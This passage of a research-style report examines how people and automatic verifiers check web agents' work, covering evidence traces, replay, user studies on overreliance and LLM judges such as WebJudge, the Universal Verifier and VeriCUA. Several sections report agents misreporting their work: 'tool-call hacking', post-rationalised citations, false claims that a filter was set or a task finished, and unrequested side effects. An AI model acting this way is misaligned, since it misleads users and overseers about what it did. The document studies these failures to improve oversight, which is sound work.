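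Missing information is also easy to overlook. In the aquarium task, a trace could lead to the correct adult and annual pass prices. No snippet would support the youth price, which the agent had estimated, but the user would notice only by checking each number. The trace probably wouldn't highlight the unticked box for Washington residents either, because the model copies visible selected values and an unticked box has none.

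Many answers also involve a calculation that isn't on any web page. HANSEL might show the prices of a museum's daily ticket and annual pass, but the user has to check whether the agent multiplied the daily price by the right number of visits.

A trace that starts from individual claims could reveal more of these gaps. *DynaRev* (2026), a test for web agents whose instructions change during a task, uses this approach in its automatic checking program. For each claim about a page, the program first looks for evidence in the website's final state. If that isn't enough, it searches the earlier recorded states for words that match the claim's subject. A page verifier then examines the matches in order and stops at the first one with enough evidence. If no match has enough evidence, the program treats the claim as unverified.

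This method should mark the aquarium's youth price as unverified instead of just leaving it unhighlighted. It could also reveal the Detroit error if one of the claims was that the agent had searched Detroit. But a person or another program first has to write the right list of claims, and the word search could miss a page that describes the same thing in different words.

### Pages the agent opened but didn't use

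The model that builds a HANSEL trace is given the agent's answer, so it might choose a page that agrees with the answer even if the agent never relied on that page. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) describes a similar fault, which it calls "post-rationalization", in systems that search for documents before answering. For example, a model may have already learned that Berlin is the capital of Germany and then cite a document that agrees. The citation is correct, but the document played no part in producing the answer.

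A trace could also credit a page that the agent didn't rely on. If an agent named a bar from memory but had also opened a page that listed it, HANSEL might present the page as the source. The agent's reasoning could help show where the name came from, but that reasoning may not reflect how the agent reached its answer.

Training can encourage agents to search without using what they find. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) calls this "tool-call hacking" and links it to training that mainly rewards the final answer. In the paper's extreme example, one agent receives a search result, writes that it has found the information, and moves on. An agent trained with the paper's method marks the result as unhelpful and tries another tool. The first agent's log would contain a search and a result, even though the result contributed nothing.

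Rewarding correct answers during training doesn't appear to fix the problem. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) compared search agents trained this way with the models they came from. For one agent, Search-R1, the rate of post-rationalised citations changed by −1.2 to +4.3 percentage points across four sets of questions, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

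A post-rationalised page can still help a user who only wants to know whether the answer is true. It misleads a user who takes it as proof that the agent did the research and therefore trusts the agent's other claims.

### The risks of replay

Replay repeats the agent's commands, but the website may respond differently. If the site has moved a filter or now asks the user to log in, a click may fail or select something else. The user might then see unfiltered apartments and blame the agent. Replay can also hide a failure. If the site ignored the agent's click on the student filter but accepts the same click during replay, the user will see the filter on, although it was off when the agent chose its answer.

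Zhang and colleagues measured how well HANSEL selects evidence, but not how often replay restores the right page state. Replay is less likely to restore it the longer the user waits, because pages change after the run. These changes also affect source links.

The browser may have lost information as well. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) tested drafts in Chromium, Firefox and Safari. When a page's address was opened afresh, all three lost unsaved text and anything in session storage (a website's temporary data for one tab), but text the page had autosaved locally came back. Restoring a closed tab recovered ordinary unsaved text in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. The test used only two artificial drafts for each case, but it points to a problem for HANSEL, which opens pages in its own browser and may need to recreate settings that existed only in the agent's browser.

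*WebOperator* (2025) describes a more careful form of replay for agents that need to go back and try a different action. The agent opens a second tab at a saved checkpoint, a page with its own address that looks the same after a refresh. It then repeats the later actions, comparing the page with a stored snapshot before each one. It uses the restored page only if every action works and every snapshot matches.

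HANSEL could use the same comparison to warn users when a restored page differs from the one the agent saw. But the warning would need to ignore small changes, or it might appear on every page with a new advertisement or price.

Some actions are unsafe to repeat. *Step-Aligned Script Generation with Verification and Recovery for Web Automation Testing* (2026) calls an action reversible if a limited number of steps, such as going back or clearing a filter, can return the site to an equivalent state with no lasting effects. Scrolling and opening a menu are reversible, but submitting a form usually isn't, because it sends data to the website's server.

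If HANSEL replayed the final click of a purchase while a user was checking it, the user might order the same thing twice. A second tab wouldn't prevent this, because the shop would treat an order from either tab as real. HANSEL's user study covered only searches for information, and Zhang and colleagues don't describe a safeguard for purchases or messages. A safer tool would stop before the final click and show a saved copy of the confirmation page instead.

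### When the trace is empty

An evidence trace can be useful even when it contains no pages. In the Mummers Museum example, where the agent named a bar from memory, Zhang and colleagues count zero evidence pages, so HANSEL would have nothing to show. The user would know straight away to look up the bar's location and access themselves.

A user could miss this gap in a flat list of links or a confident closing message. In the full log, they would have to find the agent's remark that it was using "domain knowledge". Zhang and colleagues suggest that a very short trace for a long task could be a similar warning. If an agent claims to have compared twenty hotels but the trace contains one page, the user has good reason to be suspicious.

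The warning works only if the model leaves the trace empty instead of adding a loosely related page. The accuracy test doesn't show how reliably it does this, because the researchers excluded runs in which the agent answered immediately without using the web. About one in five of the pages HANSEL returned in that test was superfluous, and one such page would make an answer from memory look sourced.

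## Do people catch more errors when evidence is linked to the answer?

People probably catch more errors when evidence is linked to the answer, but the gain seems modest, and they still accept many wrong answers. In three controlled studies, people judged web agents' answers with linked evidence and with a plainer record. Average accuracy was higher with linked evidence in all three, but only the largest had enough participants to show that the difference was unlikely to be chance. Linked evidence also raised people's confidence in the two studies that measured it. In one of those, confidence rose most when people had accepted a wrong answer.

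### How the studies worked

HANSEL reopens the pages behind an answer and highlights the key text. Zhang and colleagues tested it with 14 people from a research university. Half worked or studied in computing or engineering, and eight didn't use AI agents. Each person did eight tasks, four with HANSEL and four with a baseline that showed the agent's answer and its source links. Both interfaces also offered the step-by-step log. The tasks included the Detroit apartment search, finding the cheapest NordicTrack product at Best Buy, and working out how much a museum membership would save.

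The agent's answer was wrong in half of the tasks. Participants had five minutes per task and had to submit the correct answer, so noticing the agent's mistake wasn't enough.

After comparing three condensed displays, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues at Microsoft built a linked checklist and tested it on 12 new participants, all employees of a large technology firm. The baseline interface re-created Magentic-UI's log, screenshots and final summary. The new interface added lists of requirements and of the agent's assumptions, and clicking an item took the user to the passage or screenshot that supported it. A green tick marked each requirement the agent had met, a yellow question mark meant it had found no evidence either way, and a red cross meant it had found evidence against the requirement being met.

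Each participant judged four answers with each interface, two right and two wrong. They only had to say whether the answer was correct and rate their confidence from 1 to 7. The researchers chose questions that couldn't be settled with a single screenshot, and let participants use a browser freely.

Nguyen and colleagues tested PageGuide, the browser extension that attaches citations to page elements, on 92 students. Each student did eight tasks of up to three minutes. In four, they looked for the evidence behind an answer on one long page, and in the other four they reviewed an agent's steps across several pages. PageGuide's highlights and citations were on for only half of the tasks. On the same task, one group saw a right answer and the other saw a wrong one, so an unusually easy task couldn't favour one kind of answer.

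In each pair of figures below, the baseline comes first and the linked evidence second.

| | HANSEL | Microsoft's linked checklist | PageGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 14 | 12 | 92 |
| Tasks per interface | 56 | 48 | 368 |
| Overall accuracy | 75.0% → 82.1% | 72.9% → 77.1% | 65% → 77% |
| Accuracy when the agent was right | 89.3% → 96.4% | 91.7% → 100% (calculated) | 71% → 86% |
| Accuracy when the agent was wrong | 60.7% → 67.9% | 54.2% → 54.2% (calculated) | 60% → 70% |
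| Average time | 168 s → 130 s (correct submissions only) | 233 s → 221 s | 73 s → 67 s |
| Average confidence, out of 7 | 4.82 → 6.05 | 4.17 → 4.60 | not reported |

### How many wrong answers people caught

When the agent was wrong, participants submitted the correct answer in 19 of 28 tasks with HANSEL and 17 of 28 with the baseline. When the agent was right, they submitted the correct answer in 27 tasks with HANSEL and 25 with the baseline. HANSEL's total advantage was therefore four tasks out of 56, and half of it came from tasks where the agent was right.

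Zhang and colleagues found no significant effect of HANSEL on accuracy after adjusting for differences between tasks and between people (p = 0.29). But their estimate is very imprecise, so we can't tell from this study whether HANSEL makes people more accurate. Going by the estimate's standard error, HANSEL could have cut the odds of a correct submission (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by almost half, or multiplied them by about seven.

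These figures may also understate how many errors people noticed. Someone who noticed "Highland Park" in the location box but ran out of time before finding the cheapest apartment in Detroit would count as a failure. Zhang and colleagues don't report separate results for the Detroit task.

In the Microsoft study, participants judged 35 of 48 answers correctly with the baseline and 37 with the linked checklist. The paper doesn't say how many wrong answers they accepted, but its results table implies the number:

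- With the checklist, participants made 11 mistakes. The table has no entry for right answers that they rejected, so all 11 mistakes were wrong answers that they accepted.
- With the baseline, participants made 13 mistakes. Some of these were right answers that they rejected, and their confidence in those rejections averaged 1.50 with a standard deviation of 0.71. Two ratings, a 1 and a 2, give exactly those figures. That leaves 11 wrong answers that they accepted.

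Weighting the average confidence for each type of judgement by these counts gives the paper's overall average for each interface, which supports the counts.

Participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers (46%) with each interface, so the checklist didn't help them catch more errors in total, although a study this small could easily miss a real improvement. The small rise in overall accuracy came entirely from the two right answers that people had rejected with the baseline.

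PageGuide provides the best evidence of a benefit. Overall accuracy was 12 percentage points higher with the highlights, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.01). If the tasks were evenly split between conditions, each condition had about 184 wrong answers, of which students caught roughly 110 without the highlights and 129 with them.

Students using PageGuide still missed three in ten wrong answers. Long-page tasks were especially hard, with accuracy of 53% without highlights, barely above chance, and 62% with them. On tasks that covered several pages, accuracy rose from 76% without highlights to 88% with them.

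None of the studies found a larger gain on wrong answers than on right ones. HANSEL's gain was 7 points on both, while PageGuide's was 15 points on right answers and 10 on wrong ones. This makes sense, because a highlighted passage that matches the answer can quickly settle a user's doubts. To catch an error, the user has to notice that a passage doesn't match or that something is missing.

### How far a user can trust an accepted answer

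Half of the answers in these studies were wrong, but many agents will do better than that. To estimate how often an accepted answer would be right in practice, we need the agent's accuracy, p, the share of right answers that users accept, a, and the share of wrong answers that users accept, b:

share of accepted answers that are right = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

In the Microsoft study, people using the baseline accepted 22 of 24 right answers and 11 of 24 wrong ones. If an agent gave 100 answers and 80 were right, people accepting answers at those rates would accept about 73 of the right answers and 9 of the wrong ones, so 89% of the answers they accepted would be right. With the linked checklist, they would accept all 80 right answers and still accept about 9 wrong ones, so 90% of the answers they accepted would be right.

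A user who accepted every answer would be right 80% of the time. Checking therefore helps, but it helps about equally with either interface. The main difference is that baseline users would also reject about seven correct answers and perhaps redo those tasks unnecessarily.

The same calculation for other levels of agent accuracy, and for PageGuide, gives these results:

| Agent's accuracy | Microsoft baseline | Linked checklist | PageGuide, highlights off | PageGuide, highlights on |
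|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 57% | 59% | 54% | 66% |
| 80% | 89% | 90% | 88% | 92% |
| 95% | 97% | 98% | 97% | 98% |

PageGuide helps most when the agent is often wrong. The 2025 agents were right only roughly 40% of the time on the two benchmarks. But at that accuracy, about a third of the answers users accept would still be wrong with the highlights on.

The calculation assumes that people check just as carefully no matter how often the agent is wrong. But someone who has seen an agent succeed 19 times in a row will probably check the twentieth answer less carefully, so the figures for accurate agents may be too high.

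Checking also takes a lot of time for each error users catch. At the speeds in the Microsoft study, users would need about six hours with either interface to check 100 answers from the agent with 80% accuracy. They would catch about 11 errors, or roughly one every half hour.

### Time saved, and how baseline users checked

HANSEL's clearest benefit was speed. Participants who submitted the correct answer took 130 seconds on average with HANSEL and 168 seconds with the baseline. The difference was 43 seconds after adjusting for the task and the person, and including incorrect submissions barely changed it. Participants also found the work easier, with typical effort ratings of 2.89 out of 7 for HANSEL and 4.39 for the baseline.

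Recordings of the sessions show that people took longer with the baseline because they often redid the agent's work in their own browser. They left the interface in 40 of the 42 tasks they got right, and in ten of those they went to the browser before opening the log or a source link. Switching between the agent's answer and the browser made up 39.0% of recorded moves with the baseline and 9.6% with HANSEL.

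With HANSEL, participants went straight to the evidence pages in 44 of the 46 tasks they got right. In half of those tasks, they finished without opening another browser. Six people said the embedded pages were too small to read, and two of them blamed the video call through which they controlled the software, so participants might have stayed in HANSEL more often under normal conditions.

Redoing the task may explain why baseline accuracy was so high. A user who repeats the apartment search from scratch will probably type "Detroit" and get the right results without finding the agent's mistake. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that accuracy was similar with their two interfaces because many participants also did the tasks themselves.

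People at home may check answers less thoroughly than the study participants did. In the HANSEL study, a researcher watched each session and had asked participants to submit correct answers. Several of the Microsoft participants said they would put less effort into everyday checks, especially when little was at stake. If people skip a slow check but would do a quick one, linked evidence could improve accuracy more at home than in the laboratory. But they might also only glance at the highlights. None of the studies followed users in their daily lives.

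The Microsoft checklist saved only 12 seconds per answer overall. The saving was larger when people correctly rejected a wrong answer: they took 230 seconds with the checklist and 271 with the baseline. But there were only 13 such judgements with each interface, and the margin of error includes no difference.

We can't be sure how much time PageGuide saved, because the paper's figures are inconsistent. The reported overall average fell from 73 seconds without highlights to 67 with them. An overall average has to lie between the averages of its parts, but without highlights, students averaged 77 seconds on single-page tasks and 80 on multi-page tasks, both above 73. With highlights, they averaged 75 and 74 seconds, both above 67. The times for right and wrong answers have the same problem, and the paper doesn't explain it.

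The separate figures for right and wrong answers suggest that the highlights didn't speed up error detection. When the agent was right, average time fell from 82 seconds to 71 with highlights, but when it was wrong, the time was 76 seconds without highlights and 77 with them. The highlights did reduce manual searching. On single-page tasks, students with highlights scrolled an average of 4.6 times instead of 6.0 and selected text 1.2 times instead of 4.2.

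### What users thought of the features

Participants in the HANSEL study rated each feature's usefulness out of 5:

| Feature | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Highlighted evidence | 4.79 |
| Direct interaction with the pages | 4.64 |
| Evidence pages with titles | 4.43 |
| Step-by-step log | 3.36 |
| Source links | 3.14 |

Ten of the 14 people said the highlights directed them to the right part of the page, especially on unfamiliar websites. One, whose first language was Chinese, said the highlights reduced how much English they had to read. Another found that the red highlights blended in with Reddit's own colours.

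Participants also said HANSEL made it easier to identify potential problems in the agent's answer, rating it 4.00 out of 5, against 2.57 for the baseline. But they caught only two more wrong answers with HANSEL than with the baseline. In the PageGuide study, 79% of the students also agreed that PageGuide made errors in the agent's steps easier to spot.

These ratings reflect what people would like to use, but they are a poor measure of how many errors people will find. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) reports a similar gap. Its 16 participants rated a tool called Pista as significantly more helpful than the baseline. They detected slightly more issues per session with Pista (2.12 against 1.75), but their success rates were almost the same (53% against 50%).

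### Why higher confidence can be a problem

Confidence affects what users do next. Someone who accepts an answer but has doubts might look for a second source before paying a deposit, while someone who feels sure will probably go ahead.

HANSEL raised participants' average confidence from 4.82 to 6.05 out of 7, which was statistically significant, but didn't significantly improve their accuracy. Some of the extra confidence may have been justified, because participants could see the evidence. Zhang and colleagues don't report confidence separately for correct and incorrect submissions, so we can't tell whether people also became more confident in their incorrect submissions.

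Some participants showed signs of overreliance, which means accepting an AI's output when it is wrong. They mainly looked at whether the agent had taken the steps they expected, and accepted the answer without examining whether it had done those steps correctly. Others used the evidence pages as a starting point for their own checks.

The Microsoft results do separate the different kinds of judgement:

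| What the participant did | Confidence with the baseline | Confidence with the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Rejected a wrong answer | 3.54 | 4.23 |

With the baseline, people were much less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, so their doubt was a useful warning of errors they hadn't found. With the checklist, they were about equally confident in both cases, so their confidence no longer gave that warning.

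This result is tentative because it is based on 11 wrongly accepted answers with each interface. The estimated increase is 0.85 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 1.88, so the true effect could be very large or close to zero.

The checklist's design may explain this. Its green ticks were based on the agent's claims, so some were wrong. One participant complained that a tick made the system seem "100% confident". A checklist that showed more uncertainty, or ticked only what a separate check had confirmed, might not have the same effect.

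Another possible cause is that people check what is easiest to check. Many participants confirmed the agent's arithmetic or compared its text with the screenshots, then missed an error elsewhere. Confirming several details may have made them feel they had checked the whole answer. One participant said they could check individual facts but had to trust that the agent's search was complete.

### Why the three studies reached different results

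The studies differ most obviously in their number of participants. The HANSEL and Microsoft studies had only 24 to 28 wrong answers per interface, so chance alone could easily shift the share that people caught by 25 percentage points. The PageGuide study had about 184, so chance could shift the share by about 10 points. Its improvement on wrong answers was roughly that size, so even this result needs repeating. These margins are rough because they treat every judgement as independent, although each person made several.

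The baselines also differed. People using the Microsoft baseline had the full log, every screenshot and a browser, so a patient reader could find most of what the linked checklist pointed to. HANSEL's baseline had the log and links. PageGuide's baseline seems to have given people much less information, at least on the multi-page tasks. The main text says only the highlights and references were turned off, but an appendix says the screenshots were missing too.

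Students' comments fit the appendix. One wrote "I can only see the output", and another had to assume that an item in a shopping cart was the orange they were looking for. If the screenshots were missing, the rise from 76% to 88% on those tasks shows only that some evidence is better than almost none, not that linking evidence to the answer is better than providing the same screenshots without links. The single-page tasks are a fairer test of linking because students could read the whole page in both conditions. Accuracy on those tasks rose by nine points.

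The tasks also required different kinds of checking. A student using PageGuide had to find a passage on one long page and compare it with the answer, which is the kind of checking highlights help with most. The Microsoft questions drew on several screenshots and often depended on an unstated assumption that a highlight can't verify, such as which breed of dog the user had in mind.

Language models selected the evidence in HANSEL and PageGuide, sometimes poorly, while the Microsoft team made the links in its checklist by hand. An automated version of the checklist could help people catch more errors if it checked the agent's claims, or fewer if it linked to the wrong passages.

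### Comparing the records with each other

None of these studies shows which kind of record works best on its own. HANSEL combines a short selection of pages, restored settings, titles and highlights, and people could still open the log. If they do better with HANSEL, the reason might be the restored settings, the highlights or having fewer pages to read. The Microsoft interface likewise added a checklist, a list of assumptions, annotations and a short summary at once.

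To separate these effects, researchers would have to show different groups the same agent runs and give each group only one aid: the log, source links, screenshots, a summary or an evidence trace. No published study of web agents seems to have done this.

In the nearest comparison, *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), participants looked for mistakes in a language model's reasoning, shown either as ordinary text or in one of three interactive formats. They identified the exact step with the error 85.2% of the time with an interactive graph and 66.1% with ordinary text. All three interactive formats improved accuracy, which suggests that presentation can matter even when the reasoning is the same.

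However, those participants could find the mistake by following the reasoning on the screen. The reasoning in a web agent's log might be logical even when the agent is on the wrong page, so laying it out more clearly wouldn't necessarily help.

*XAI for Coding Agent Failures* compared kinds of record more directly. Ten software developers and ten people in non-technical jobs tried to explain coding agents' failures using raw logs, explanations written by a language model, or structured reports. But they knew from the start that the agent had failed, as did the people who reviewed recordings of failed runs.

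### Prompts that make users think before accepting

Zhang and colleagues, like Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, suggest reducing overreliance with "cognitive forcing functions", which are steps that make users stop and think before they can continue. For example, the software might hide an AI's recommendation until the user has made their own judgement. The idea comes from fields such as aviation and medicine. A doctor, for instance, may have to name an alternative diagnosis before settling on the first.

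Buçinca and colleagues reported in 2021 that such steps reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did when people made decisions with an AI's help. People tended to find the most effective versions frustrating or complicated. The study looked at AI recommendations, so participants didn't have a long record of an agent's work to check.

A newer experiment is closer to that situation. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, one group answered short questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, a second answered short questions about how the result would change if a key step were different, a third answered both kinds, and a fourth answered none.

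The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without making the work more mentally demanding. Adding the "what if" questions didn't help and may have made things worse, even though participants thought they were the more helpful kind. This is another reason not to choose a design by user ratings alone.

The result suggests a change to the Microsoft checklist, which listed the agent's assumptions but let people skim them and move on. In the aquarium task from the team's first study, a prompt could instead have the user state what the agent had assumed about where the family lived. For the Detroit search, it could have the user type the city shown in the location box before accepting the apartment. The second prompt would be harder to answer without looking at the page, but the software would first have to identify the location as worth checking.

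These prompts don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people used an AI to help them judge the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing steps failed to reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy thinking hard about problems, and those people may need prompts most. But *AI Watchdog* also cites work in which people judged claims better when the AI presented its assessment as a question than when it gave an explanation.

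Neither HANSEL nor the linked checklist has such a prompt, and neither team has tested one. HANSEL saved people about 40 seconds per task, so a prompt that took that long to answer would cancel the saving. Users who saw the same prompt after every search might also soon start answering it without looking at the evidence.

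## Can an automatic checker read the record for the user?

An automatic checker can read every step and screenshot of a long run, which few users will do. The best checkers now pass few failed runs, but they also reject many successful runs. The user also has to trust one language model to check another.

An automatic checker, which researchers call a verifier or judge, reads the user's request and some or all of the trajectory. It returns a verdict of success or failure, usually with a written explanation. Some verifiers also score each requirement or identify the step where the run went wrong. Researchers built the verifiers described here mainly to score agents on benchmarks and select good runs for training. So the tests compare the verifiers' verdicts with annotators' labels, and don't measure whether the verifiers help ordinary users.

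### What the checker reads

*WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes an early verifier used to score the paper's own web agent. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) presents WebJudge, and *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) presents the Universal Verifier. The three verifiers read different parts of the record.

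| Verifier | Screenshots | Actions | Agent's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's evaluator | All, or the most recent if there are too many | No | Yes |
| WebJudge | Those rated relevant to the task | Yes | No |
| Universal Verifier | The most relevant ones for each requirement | Yes | Yes |

In a test on 300 tasks, WebVoyager's evaluator agreed with people 75.3% of the time when it saw only the last screenshot and 85.3% when it saw all of them. Its instructions are to trust the screenshot if it conflicts with the answer, but to "choose to believe the content" if the answer contains something that no screenshot shows. Under the second rule, the evaluator could accept the youth price that the agent estimated in the aquarium task and the bar that another agent named from memory.

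*Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-grained Evaluation* (2026) still used this method, giving GPT-4o the agent's answer and the final 15 screenshots. In a longer run, those screenshots might not show a filter that the agent set wrongly near the start.

Xue and colleagues left the agent's answer out of WebJudge's input because some agents don't give one, and because false claims in the answers had often led WebVoyager's evaluator to pass failed runs. WebJudge first lists the key points in the request, then rates each screenshot from 1 to 5 for relevance and keeps those that score 3 or more. It then judges the run using the key points, the selected screenshots and the list of actions.

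Selecting screenshots matters most for long runs. OpenAI's Operator often produced more than 100 screenshots. Agreement between WebVoyager's evaluator and people fell sharply as runs got longer, while WebJudge's agreement with people stayed fairly high even at 80 steps.

WebJudge is also strict about page settings. If the user asks for items under $50 and the agent filters for items under $25, WebJudge marks the run as failed. This strictness is useful because wrong or missing filters and sorting accounted for 57.7% of Operator's failures in the same study. In the Detroit run, WebJudge could catch the mistake by comparing the city in the request with the location box. But without the final answer, it is unlikely to detect that an agent reached the right page and then reported the wrong number.

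### How the Universal Verifier checks a run

The Universal Verifier keeps the agent's answer but treats it as a claim to test. A language model first uses only the user's request to write a list of requirements, each worth a number of points. In early versions, the model wrote and scored the requirements in a single step, and it tended to write lenient ones that the agent's work would meet.

The old version of the verifier also invented requirements. One task was to find a concert in Nashville and some songs by the performers. The old version deducted points for missing ticket prices and web links, which nobody had asked for, and failed a run that the improved version passed. The improved version can also mark a requirement as conditional. For example, the price of a window seat on a direct flight counts only if there is a direct flight.

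Next, the model rates every screenshot against every requirement and keeps the best few for each. In one run, the agent had to find the face wash that *GQ* or *Men's Health* rated best and buy it on Amazon. One screenshot scored 10 for identifying the product and 0 for progress with the purchase, while the last one scored the reverse. For the Detroit run, this method should pair the requirement "in Detroit" with a screenshot of the location box, even if other screenshots show the chosen apartment more clearly.

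The verifier then scores the run twice, first from the agent's text alone and then with the screenshots. A difference between the two scores can expose a claim that the pages don't support. In one case, an agent reported that an AI model had improved an image-captioning score by 6.2%, but the abstract the agent had opened gave 2.8%. The verifier also looks for pages the agent needed but never opened. An agent fails this check if it names the top hockey team in the NHL's Western Conference after looking at only one of the conference's two divisions.

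The checker looks for side effects in a separate pass, because no list of requirements can cover everything an agent might do. For example, one agent was asked to compare shipping options for a car part and also added the part to the shopping cart.

Finally, the verifier judges process and outcome separately. The process score is

process = points earned / points available

and counts only the requirements that apply. Suppose the Detroit task has 3 points for the city, 2 for the student filter, 2 for the price sort and 3 for reporting the first listing. The agent would lose the 3 points for the city and score 0.7. It would keep the points for the listing, because the verifier tries not to penalise later steps for an earlier mistake. The outcome is a yes-or-no judgement of whether a reasonable user would consider the task done, and here it would be a failure. An agent that meets a login page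 it can't pass, and says so, can get full marks for process and still fail on outcome.

The verifier also reports the type of each failure it finds and the step where it occurred. The whole process takes a lot of computing. One typical run with 47 screenshots and three requirements needed 65 calls to a language model.

### How often the verdicts are right

A verifier's false positive rate is the share of failed runs that it passes, and its false negative rate is the share of successful runs that it rejects. Rosset and colleagues measured both on CUAVerifierBench, a set of 246 runs by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft agent. In-house experts labelled 140 of the runs. Annotators managed by an outside company, Browserbase, labelled the other 106, which came from tasks in Online-Mind2Web.

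| Verifier and model | False positives, in-house set | False positives, outside set | False negatives, in-house set | False negatives, outside set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's evaluator, GPT-4o | 45% | 60% | 24% | 12% |
| WebVoyager's evaluator, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 28% | 44% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 40% | 33% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 26% | 57% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 8% | 32% | 31% |

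The paper's main comparison reports false positive rates near zero for the Universal Verifier and at least 45% and 22% for the other two. Part of that gap comes from the newer model. When the researchers ran all three verifiers on GPT-5.2, the older designs passed far fewer failed runs but also rejected more successful ones. The outside set is the fairer test, because the researchers used the in-house set to develop the Universal Verifier. On the outside set, the Universal Verifier and the upgraded WebJudge rejected about the same share of successful runs, but the Universal Verifier passed less than a third as many failed ones, so its design does seem to help.

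Earlier judges did worse on a broader test. *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,302 runs by agents built on four language models, and experts labelled each one. None of the 12 AI judges tested reached 70% precision, so at least three in ten of the runs that each judge passed had failed. WebJudge with o4-mini later reached 82.0% precision on the same benchmark, but it rejected many successful runs.

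Some judges in that benchmark accepted what the agent had written. In one run, an agent tried several times to apply a search filter, then claimed in its reasoning that it had succeeded. No filter was on, but the judge repeated the claim and passed the run. In another, the user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal, but the agent only put it in the cart, and the judge described this as a purchase.

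Warnings about side effects were much less reliable. When a judge built on GPT-4o mini reported a side effect, the experts agreed only about 7% of the time. A user who checked one of these warnings would usually find nothing wrong, though a newer model may do better.

Experts' labels aren't a perfect standard either. Rosset and colleagues rechecked 30 runs that the AgentRewardBench experts had marked as successful, and disagreed with the experts on eight.

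### When people see the verdict first

Rosset and colleagues say the Universal Verifier agrees with people as often as people agree with each other. On the outside set, this holds for process, where kappa was 0.43 between the verifier and annotators who hadn't yet seen its verdict, and 0.36 to 0.45 between annotators, depending on the measure. For outcome, it holds only for labels the annotators gave after seeing the verdict.

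The annotators first judged each run without seeing the verifier's verdict. Agreement on the outcome, measured by kappa, was 0.39 between the verifier and the annotators and 0.57 between annotators. The verifier rejected 62% of the runs that the annotators considered successful. When the researchers then showed the annotators the verifier's verdict and reasons, kappa between them and the verifier rose to 0.63.

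The annotators changed 34 of their outcome verdicts (16.6%), and 31 of those changes were from success to failure. One annotator described several errors that the verifier had pointed out:

- An agent looking for the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 set the right filters and sorted by price, but chose a car when a cheaper one was visible in the results.
- An agent found the right list of Brooklyn neighbourhood maps but never gave it to the user.
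- An agent listed services at UPS pick-up points that sounded normal but didn't appear in any screenshot.

The annotator at first gave these runs too much credit because the work looked methodical. People in the user studies accepted wrong answers for the same reason, so a checker that identifies a specific error could help users who would otherwise be misled by a list of sensible steps.

But only one of the 34 changes went against the verifier, so some annotators may simply have deferred to it. We don't know how often they did, because the researchers didn't plant any wrong verdicts to see whether people would reject them.

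### Checkers that gather new evidence

A verifier that reads only the record can't find anything that isn't in it. In October 2026, Sun, Yu and colleagues at Google and the University of Hong Kong published *VeriCUA*, a verifier that inspects the device after the agent stops. It can take a new screenshot, open a saved file or look in an app's database. For example, if an agent says it has saved a note, the verifier can look for it in storage.

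VeriCUA separates "attested" evidence, such as the contents of a file, from "asserted" evidence, such as the agent's message that it has finished. Asserted evidence can suggest where to look, but it can't satisfy a requirement by itself. The software also rejects any finding that doesn't cite a check it ran. If the evidence is inconclusive, the verifier can decline to give a verdict.

| Test environment | Failed runs passed, one-call judge | Failed runs passed, VeriCUA | Runs VeriCUA decided | Accuracy on decided runs |
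|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android apps | 15.4% | 7.7% | 82% | 95.1% |
| Desktop software | 27.9% | 13.9% | 78% | 88.7% |
| Scientific software | 24.8% | 5.4% | 70% | 91.6% |

VeriCUA also rejected about 80% of agents' false reports that they had completed a task. Its "I don't know" verdict is useful because it identifies the runs that a person still needs to check.

In these tests, VeriCUA could inspect the machine the agent had used. But when a task changes something on a live website, a checker can't read the company's database. It could reopen a page or look at the user's order history, but it would face the same problems as replay, such as expired logins and changed prices. When VeriCUA had only recordings of web tasks, its accuracy was 82.7%, barely above the 81.3% of the best competing judge. In 23% of those runs, it couldn't reach a conclusion and used its initial judgment from a single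 reading of the record instead.

### What a verdict is worth to a user

How far to trust a verdict depends on how often the agent is right, as with users' own checks. The table below applies the Universal Verifier's error rates on the outside set (8% false positives and 31% false negatives) to agents of different accuracy.

| Agent's accuracy | Passed answers that are right | Rejected answers that are wrong |
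|---|---|---|
| 40% | 85% | 82% |
| 80% | 97% | 43% |
| 95% | 99% | 14% |

If an agent is right 80% of the time, a pass is good evidence that its answer is correct, but more than half of the rejections would be false alarms. A user who discarded every rejected answer would throw away about 25 correct answers in every 100. A rejection is more useful as a reason to open the step that the verifier names.

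These rates may not hold for another agent or another kind of task. When He and colleagues tested WebVoyager's evaluator with GPT-4o on their own agent, its agreement with people had a kappa of 0.72. On the outside set in CUAVerifierBench, the same method with GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.13. The Universal Verifier could also lose accuracy on tasks unlike those in its tests, such as booking travel through a user's account.

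The choice of model also affects the verdict. He and colleagues had GPT-4V, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each judge agents built on all three models. Claude ranked the Claude agent first, with a success rate of 61.6%, while the other two ranked it last, at 52.8% and 55.4%. A checker built on the same model as the agent might score it too highly or repeat its factual errors. In the Detroit run, a model that wrongly treats Highland Park as a Detroit neighbourhood could make the error as the agent and then approve it as the checker.

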